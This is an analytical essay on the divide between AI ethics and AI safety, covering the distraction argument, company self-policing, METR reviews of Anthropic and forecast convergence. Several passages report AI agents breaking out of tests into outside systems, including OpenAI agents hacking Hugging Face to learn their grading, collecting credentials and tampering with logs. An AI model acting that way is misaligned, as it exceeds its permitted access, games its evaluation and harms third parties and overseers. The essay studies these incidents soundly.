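The argument is roughly that a product that could end the world must be powerful, so investors and armies should want it. If the danger is new and highly technical, ordinary consumer, labour and copyright law seems irrelevant, and only the people building the technology seem qualified to write the rules. Officials who are discussing superintelligence also have less time to ask how the companies got their data. The argument doesn't assume that executives are lying, because a sincere warning can be just as profitable.

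Gebru also denies the forecast, telling Duran that "magical machine gods don't exist". Only the part of the argument that calls the warnings false advertising depends on that denial. If both sides agreed on a 20% risk of catastrophe, the warnings would be accurate, and the case against letting companies police themselves would get stronger, because a firm that might kill everyone is the last one that should oversee itself.

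### Which of these claims could evidence settle?

Whether AI executives believe their own warnings is a factual question, but it matters less than people on either side tend to assume. An insurance salesman profits from the fear of fire, but he may still be right that a house has dangerous wiring. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) propose a camp for people who think both that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone.

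Gebru's account of the motives is also hard to test as it stands. She told Duran that the companies were amplifying the rhetoric because of their coming stock listings, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to list, so her explanation would fit whether they listed or not. Anthropic did file to go public, and according to Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), it warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". That could be a boast about how powerful the models are, but companies also put warnings in such filings so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding something.

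A more useful question is whether talk of catastrophe leads to weaker rules. The White House standards are some evidence that it does. They were voluntary, even though AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer and executives had spent weeks publicly calling for a slowdown. But blaming the warnings for this requires knowing what the government would have done without them. According to Kornbluh, the administration had opposed AI regulation from the start and reversed its predecessor's executive order, so it might have issued equally mild standards anyway, or none. Companies also don't welcome every rule justified by the risk of catastrophe. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Dean Ball also opposed.

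No evidence could refute some of the critics' claims. Suppose a company publishes all its test results, pays its data workers well and keeps every promise. It then builds a superintelligence that does exactly what the company wants. Most of the usual worries about losing control would be gone, but one could still ask who gave the company permission. People who think the decision to build superintelligence belongs to the public will object even if it turns out well. Some of them work in AI safety. Under the Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition on superintelligence, for example, proof of safety would not be enough to lift the ban without public support.

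People object to concentrated private power for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Many expect the owners to abuse it, which is a prediction. Others think it is wrong for anyone to be at another's mercy, however kindly they are treated. A tenant whose landlord could evict them on a whim has this second kind of complaint, even if the landlord never does.

The first version is common well outside AI ethics. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on which three of 24 risks they were most concerned about causing harm by 2030. The centralisation of power came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and ahead of dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Because the question was about harm, the results don't show how many of the experts would object to a monopoly that harmed nobody.

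### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Researchers have tested the distraction argument more than any other part of the critique. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead. This is a claim about distraction, and not just a complaint about bad arguments, only if talk of existential risk takes away something that present harms would otherwise have received.

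*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into premises and examines whether talk of existential risk caused the effects that critics attribute to it, and whether those effects drew anything away from current harms. Critics often say such talk inflated investment in AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush to build more systems then made people worry. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from current harms. This is very close to Gebru's complaint, which therefore holds up even under a fairly unsympathetic examination.

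Events in 2023 provided a rough natural test of whether attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms. Attention to extinction rose sharply that spring with the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, but by the end of the year there was little sign that attention to present harms had fallen as a result. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Google searches for "algorithmic bias" were about half a standard deviation higher after the wave of coverage than in the months before it. Searches for Whittaker and Buolamwini rose too, while those for Emily Bender fell very slightly.

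Funding didn't fall either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years. In August 2023 it gave $1.1 million over two, raising the annual amount from about $333,000 to $550,000. Its support for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

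These figures rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss. ChatGPT had made every AI topic more popular, so ethics organisations might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the spring. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November does look like what the critics feared. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with existential danger, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were a better place to address present harms. That may be sensible, because a global catastrophe needs an international meeting more than a biased hiring system does, but a critic could reply that those other processes don't bring world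 leaders together.

Unlike these comparisons, an experiment can change only what people read about AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated various dangers.

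The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows the headlines' effect on those ratings, compared with the control group. The adjusted *p*-values allow for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, and values below 0.05 are conventionally significant.

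| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

Five of the six changes are increases. The exception, in the bottom row, comes from the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, though the result narrowly missed significance. A biased loan decision may well seem smaller to someone who has been thinking about extinction. But the effect didn't reappear in the larger third study. The 95% confidence interval there, calculated from the unadjusted *p*-value of 0.45, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4 on the ten-point scale, so any fall was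 probably very slight.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, takes this as proof that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines reduce the public's concern, and found no consistent sign that they do. Their main test used ratings, which let people give every danger the top score, whereas legislators and foundations have to divide limited time and money. The experiments also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, while the critics are complaining about years of conferences, lobbying and hiring.

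*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The House of Lords has itself warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, but that warning doesn't show where money and staff went afterwards. A better experiment would brief some legislative staff on human extinction and others on an unrelated subject, then ask them all to divide a fixed number of hearing days among AI's dangers.

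*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, warnings of extinction are unlikely to make the public forget present harms, but AI safety campaigns that spend their money on such warnings may miss a chance to win support for any regulation at all.

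Even a perfect measurement wouldn't end the argument, because calling a shift in attention a "distraction" implies that it was a mistake. Suppose researchers proved that warnings of catastrophe had moved 10% of a regulator's budget away from work on discrimination. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% might call that a distraction, while someone who puts it at 20% might call it an overdue correction.

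### Safety researchers who don't trust the companies

People who disagree with Gebru about nearly everything else have come to support her claim that companies can't be left to police themselves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), an AI safety researcher, observes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. They publish scores on tests of alignment, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" the companies.

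Anthropic, which presents itself as the most safety-minded of the leading developers, has supplied some of the evidence against letting AI companies police themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In August, while preparing transcripts to show the evaluation group METR, employees noticed a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Preparing for outside review had therefore improved the company's work before the review began. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

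The company also has safeguards meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. An oversight isn't a lie, and the public knows about both failures because Anthropic disclosed them. But anyone who relied on the safeguards was relying on protection that those conversations lacked.

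METR has since reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

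Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it, and did neither. It had also announced that six METR employees would get nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team. The first results of this arrangement appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

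That explanation would satisfy someone who fears a race, since secrets about how to build AI faster are dangerous in a rival's hands, but it would not satisfy Gebru, because keeping those secrets also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. The redactions have both effects, and people who can't read the redacted passages can't tell which one the company cared about.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) had predicted trouble in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many friends at the companies. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of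 those employees. Its later criticisms of Anthropic suggest that these ties haven't stopped it from speaking out. But Gyges's point about authority still holds, because a bank can't black out the parts of its accounts that a supervisor finds most informative, and Anthropic did something close to that.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. Korbak said he had been told the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a letter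 to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared that the handling of their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. An outsider can't tell from this who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and safety researchers can mishandle them. But OpenAI decided what counted as a violation, investigated it and chose the penalty, so the case shows the problem with self-policing even if the company was right on every point. It also gives safety researchers a grievance similar to Gebru's against Google.

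### If both sides distrusted the companies equally

People who distrust AI companies can still disagree about what to do. Cotra complains that nobody can verify what the companies claim, and better evidence would largely address that complaint. Even a perfect audit would not satisfy someone who denies that the companies have any right to make these decisions. If everyone agreed about the risk and how far to trust the companies, they would probably still disagree about at least three things.

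One disagreement is about whether to work for AI companies. Kornbluh reports that Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, has warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over a similar fear. Gebru joined Google hoping to change it and was fired. Part of the disagreement is about how much influence insiders have, which varies. A board member can vote on the company's decisions, while the three dismissed researchers couldn't keep their jobs. The rest is about complicity, as in the dispute over whether people at reckless AI companies should quit at once.

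They would also argue about licensing. A law that requires companies to get permission before training powerful models can protect the largest companies, even though it appears to restrain them. If the tests, audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting anyone who trains models with less than a set amount of computing power. Whether licensing entrenches the leading firms therefore depends heavily on how legislators write the law and whether those firms help write it.

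If some entrenchment is unavoidable, though, a safety researcher who distrusts every AI company may prefer five companies to five hundred, because inspectors can watch five more closely. An ethics researcher who distrusts them just as much may want to break them up, because five very rich companies can put pressure on the inspectors. Whether inspectors can oversee a few strong firms better than many weak ones is a hard factual question. But even if concentration made a catastrophe slightly less likely, people would still have to decide how much private power to accept in return.

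The third dispute is whether existing law is enough. Gebru wants courts to hold companies liable as they would any other business. Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, is already trying to make that happen. He brought the first lawsuits over the use of copyrighted works to train generative AI, and in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) he counts 142 such cases in the United States. He thinks stories about rogue AIs designing a supervirus mostly express fear and don't point to realistic policy changes. But he considers it plausible that AIs will hack their way out of confinement, and notes that they have begun to.

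But relying on old laws doesn't keep out the companies' influence. If a company can persuade officials to write a new rule in its favor, it may also be able to persuade them to support a favorable interpretation of an existing law. Butterick mentions that the US government has told a court that it regards training on copyrighted works as fair use.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, argue that new law is needed because of the summer's incidents. The models that attacked Hugging Face and government websites were unreleased and still in development or testing, so rules about what a company may sell came too late. MacCarthy and Beier want legal measures to make the development process itself safe. Hugging Face could presumably still sue over a break-in, whatever stage the model had reached, but only after the damage was done. A rule about how to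 run experiments might prevent the damage.

This matters less for most harms, because the fear of paying damages makes companies careful in advance. But that fear deters too little when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Kornbluh puts Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion. If a company worth that much takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, the expected harm is 0.01 × $100 trillion, or $1 trillion. The company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most 0.01 × $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. It would have a financial reason to take the risk for any expected profit above $15 billion, about one sixty-seventh of the expected harm to others. Human extinction would also leave no court to award damages.

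A shared forecast could change minds here. Someone who expects AI to cause wrongful arrests, stolen work and the occasional break-in can reasonably think that courts and existing laws are enough, if judges enforce them. If that person came to believe in a 20% risk of extinction, they would no longer think liability was enough, and they would have a reason to support controls on development without trusting the companies any more than before. But the forecast would not settle what the companies owe for what they have already done. A court can order a company to pay for the books it copied and still let it own the model, and a writer who never agreed to help build that model may not regard the payment as justice.

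## Have the two sides moved closer as AI became more capable?

The years since 2020 are a crude substitute for a study in which both communities rank policies under the same forecast. AI became far more capable in that time, while most people's basic values probably changed little. Growing evidence of powerful AI should therefore have drawn AI ethics and AI safety together if the divide comes from forecasts, and left them about as far apart as before if it comes from values.

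### How far timelines have shortened

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, was about three decades away. That date is still more than twenty years off, but estimates of less than ten years are now common in AI safety. Three contributors to "AI 2027" gave median guesses for strong AGI that are now between four and nine years away. They are more worried than most people, and strong AGI isn't quite what Cotra was forecasting, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. Even so, different definitions alone can't explain a gap of fifteen years or more.

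Much of the change follows from what AI can now do. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that leading models complete in half of their attempts, judged by how long the tasks take skilled people. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Starting from one-hour tasks, a year of progress would bring models to tasks of a little over three hours at the older pace, and eight to sixteen hours at the newer one. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

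Williams also thinks the forecasting record favours the people who expected rapid progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. A single miss is weak evidence about anyone's judgement, but it gives sceptics a reason to be less sure that progress will be slow. It matters less for forecasts of danger, because the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already expected powerful AI this century and still thought catastrophe very unlikely.

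### The same evidence can push forecasts apart

Checking whether the two sides' probabilities have moved closer together can be a misleading test of convergence. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% and a safety researcher puts it at 20%. Both see the same news, and both think such news is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes's rule, each should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten. The table shows the result for evidence of different strengths.

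| How many times likelier the evidence is if catastrophe is coming | Sceptic | Safety researcher | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No evidence yet | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 points |
| 2 | 0.24% | 33.3% | 33.1 points |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71.4% | 70.2 points |
| 50 | 5.7% | 92.6% | 86.9 points |
| 1,000 | 54.6% | 99.6% | 45.0 points |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 99.96% | 7.6 points |

The gap between their estimates more than quadruples before it starts to close. At a ratio of ten, the sceptic has responded to the evidence exactly as strongly as the safety researcher, yet the sceptic now looks stubborn and the safety researcher terrified. So we can infer very little about people's values from the wildly different numbers they still give in 2026.

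A more useful question is whether individual sceptics have changed their views, and whether they now want different policies. A sceptic whose estimate of the risk rises from 0.12% to 1.2% may start to support measures that once seemed excessive. People also disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is, as they did last summer.

### The July break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how the test was graded. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's views before and after the news are useful to compare, because Narayanan had restated their position only a couple of weeks before it came out.

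*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, described AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argued that this wouldn't take drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, defended this framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, and didn't think any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

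By 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan had revised several of these views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, because they had underplayed how uneven its abilities are.

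They now agree with the safety community that technical and policy measures to prevent loss of control are urgently needed. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they would put additional money into control before alignment, where control means methods that limit what an AI can do whatever its goals are. They reject the view, which they attribute to the safety community, that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather build defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

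Kapoor and Narayanan think the break-in also supports part of their theory, because the public learned about rogue agents while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would know about an agent that covered its tracks well.

Their exception for a discontinuity may also be hard to apply. In an assessment of Anthropic that Williams cites, METR found that the company's models had been improving on standard tests at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself. A near-doubling isn't obviously a discontinuity, and unless people agree in advance on how much acceleration would count as one, both sides could take the same trend as support for their own view.

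Many other critics saw the break-in as a failure by OpenAI rather than a warning about machines. A week after the disclosure, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that the agents had reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour rather than management's decisions risk helping the company defend itself. Gary Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, cites a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

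The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, objects to calling the episode "hacking" and says the agents simply followed a logical path that OpenAI had failed to close off. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, also dislikes talk of rogue machines, but describes the agents getting past internal barriers, collecting leaked credentials and tampering with logs, which is hard to reconcile with Higgins's account. But Higgins is right that METR's investigation did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how much damage the agents did. Outsiders would need to know both to tell carelessness from a real difficulty in controlling the agents.

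Dean Ball, who had wanted empirical evidence before supporting regulation, did become more worried after the break-in. But no well-known sceptic seems to have said beforehand that such a break-in would change their mind. The closest thing to an agreed test was the adversarial collaboration's question about whether models could survive on their own outside the laboratory. Breaking into a website doesn't show that they can, and the median sceptic had expected even a clear yes to raise their forecast only to 1%.

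Negligence also makes the break-in harder to interpret. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods of control would have prevented it. If so, it could easily have happened even if careful engineers can keep AI in check, and a sceptic can learn little from it about whether they can. A sceptic would learn more if agents escaped from a company that had taken every known precaution.

However, even if AI can be controlled, a catastrophe could happen because companies in a hurry don't bother to control it. Anyone who expected AI to stay safe because its makers would be sensible should be alarmed by a story about ignored warnings, even if the technical problem turns out to be easy. Kapoor and Narayanan's admission that they trusted companies too much is therefore more important than it may seem.

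### The quarrel of September 2026

The quarrel began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 or 8 September (accounts differ). Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Coxon's public warning received 159 million views and Evan Hubinger's reply supporting it received 41 million. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Hubinger had been saying similar things since at least 2022, when hardly anyone outside the field was listening.

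In *Ex-Anthropic And OpenAI Researcher Warns That AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, Gowdy (2026) reports that Coxon insisted the warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives expressed more fear in private than in public.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the reaction partly to timing. The break-in and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations had already persuaded more people outside the industry that AI might matter to them. But Lambert also thinks fear spreads because it makes a simple story, so the size of the audience doesn't measure the quality of the evidence.

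Some of the first people to allege a plot had nothing to do with AI ethics. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter in 2023, calling the affair a "psy op". Musk was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher who suspected a public relations campaign to help Democrats regulate AI. Thayer had found that people worried about extinction spread Coxon's post in its first minutes, and that two major funders of AI safety, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also investors in Anthropic. The investments are a real conflict of interest. The early sharing proves much less, since people who fear extinction would naturally share a warning about it.

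Others denied the forecast but wanted governments to act anyway. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that it may not be possible, and that simply enlarging language models won't produce it. Newport also dismisses the idea of AI improving itself as a "rhetorical crutch". METR's finding about Anthropic makes that dismissal harder to maintain, because AI already seems to be speeding up the development of better AI. The finding doesn't show that the process will end in superintelligence.

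Newport's second argument doesn't depend on the first. He argues that people who think they are racing to build the most powerful technology in history will care less about the damage they do on the way. He compares OpenAI's experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a contest. The labs' behaviour has led him to call for intervention, which many safety researchers also want, though he still expects "cyber mayhem" and not the extinction they warn of.

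On 14 September, Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and "AI war machines" while executives get rich. Five days later, O'Connell (2026) wrote in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry attract investment.

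Alex Turner had left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, so the accusation that he ignored war machines fits him poorly. He still ranked extinction as the greater danger. His example shows that someone can give up a job over a present danger and still think another is worse, though one person's priorities can't show how a legislature will divide its attention. Turner and Lennard may fully agree on whether autonomous weapons are wrong.

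The journalist Kelsey Piper replied that critics' examples of "real" harm have shifted. There is some evidence for this. In 2023 the *Stochastic Parrots* team emphasised exploited workers, stolen data and synthetic media, whereas Lennard's summary highlights data centres and weapons. But *Stochastic Parrots* had already criticised the environmental impact of large models in 2021, so the list isn't entirely new. A changing list also doesn't prove bad faith, because AI now affects more people in more ways. It does suggest that the line between real and speculative harm moves as AI improves, and that people who attend only to present harms will always respond late to the next one.

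The argument continued in October, when the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real answer to Coxon and Hubinger concerns "the framing", not the numbers or probabilities. He thinks the industry has taught the public to see its engineers as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, so journalists assume that the people building AI must know best. He quotes Emily Bender's complaint about how journalists were deciding who counts as an expert.

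If Ball is right, a shared forecast wouldn't end the quarrel. But his argument depends on forecasts more than he suggests, and his title is itself a forecast. If the risk of extinction is above 10%, as Hubinger estimated, journalists who report it aren't merely repeating a company's myth, no matter who told them about it. People could still object that the journalists should have asked somebody outside the industry.

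In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no ties to companies. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and about 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander adds that several company leaders issued the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence against the theory that the industry invented the fear to sell its products. But it does little to answer Lennard's complaint about attention, since an honest warning can still draw attention away from other subjects.

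### Who has moved, and towards what?

Williams calls sceptics who have kept up with the evidence "responsible", and counts Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among them. They don't call today's systems stochastic parrots or deny abilities the systems plainly have. They accept that AI is heading towards automating its own research, surpassing people at most mental work and transforming society, but dispute how fast and how far this will go. Williams leans towards their view but thinks none of their arguments is decisive. He therefore thinks they have to allow that the people predicting imminent superintelligence may be right, and that governments should take that possibility seriously.

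This is a substantial convergence on facts. These sceptics once argued over whether superintelligence was a fantasy, and now argue over its timing and scale. But Williams's examples mostly come from the debate about AI progress, not from AI ethics.

It is much harder to name a leading ethics researcher who has made a similar move. Timnit Gebru told Democracy Now! in October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, that claims of existential risk were overblown. Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, still describes a language model as a "probabilistic text-prediction engine" that performs the same operation whether its output is true or false. On this view, calling an error a "hallucination" is misleading because the word implies that the model normally perceives the truth.

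The complaint about the word is reasonable, but a description of how a model produces text doesn't set a limit on what the model can achieve. If a computer has checked every step of a proof, the proof is correct even if its author had no concept of truth. A program that predicts text can also produce the commands for a cyberattack. Someone who forecasts little danger on the basis of Sinha's description needs a further argument.

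Some people have moved in the other direction, from accepting a forecast of powerful AI to worrying about who will hold power. Borretti (2026) writes in *The Education of a Doomer* that he used to be an optimist, and expected people either to find new jobs or to enjoy a long holiday on a state income. Then he began to think about politics, and asked why a state would keep paying people with no economic or political power if the economy no longer needed human workers. Truck drivers and factory workers can now strike to pressure a government. They couldn't if AI did their jobs, and a state that could use AI to fight its wars would be free to repress them.

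An ethics researcher would recognise this concern about power and dependence, but Borretti reached it by taking seriously a forecast that many in AI ethics reject. His case suggests that if ethics researchers came to expect superhuman AI soon, they might conclude that their existing worries about power had become far more urgent, rather than start to think like Yudkowsky.

### Why six years of events can't settle it

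Several other things changed as AI became more capable. The companies' conduct, for example, gave people a new reason to want restraint that had nothing to do with timelines. Nguyen and colleagues report that by November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the break-in. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher might both support those inquiries because OpenAI had behaved recklessly. They would then agree on policy, but shared anger could explain their agreement just as well as shared forecasts could.

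More capable AI also does more harm in the present, because it needs more data centres and has more uses in war. The same progress that makes a safety researcher more worried about extinction can therefore give an ethics researcher more reason to concentrate on current harms. Both could have responded sensibly to the last six years without their priorities moving closer. Some people's values may have changed too, especially if they came to believe that their own children were in danger.

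Surveys can also miss people who change their minds, because they may stop counting as members of their old community. Suppose 100 ethics researchers all put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%, and then 20 of them come to believe it is 20% and take jobs in AI safety. The average forecast of the original 100 has risen to about 4.1%. But anyone who surveys AI ethics researchers afterwards will find only the 80 who stayed, whose average is still 0.12%, and may conclude that ethics researchers never respond to evidence.

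Something like this may already have happened on a small scale. When Narayanan and Kapoor turned away from present-day harms in 2025, they also renamed their newsletter, which had been called *AI Snake Oil*. It is unclear whether their change of mind after the break-in counts as movement by AI ethics, by a third group or by no group. A fairer comparison would follow the same people from 2020 onwards, whatever they now work on or call themselves.

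It would still be hard to tell from such a comparison what people would do if they believed a forecast they now reject. Gebru still rejects the high estimates of catastrophe, Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale, and Sinha thinks the language of such predictions is misleading. They could be refusing to put extinction first because their values differ from those of safety researchers, or because they share those values but think the forecast is wrong.
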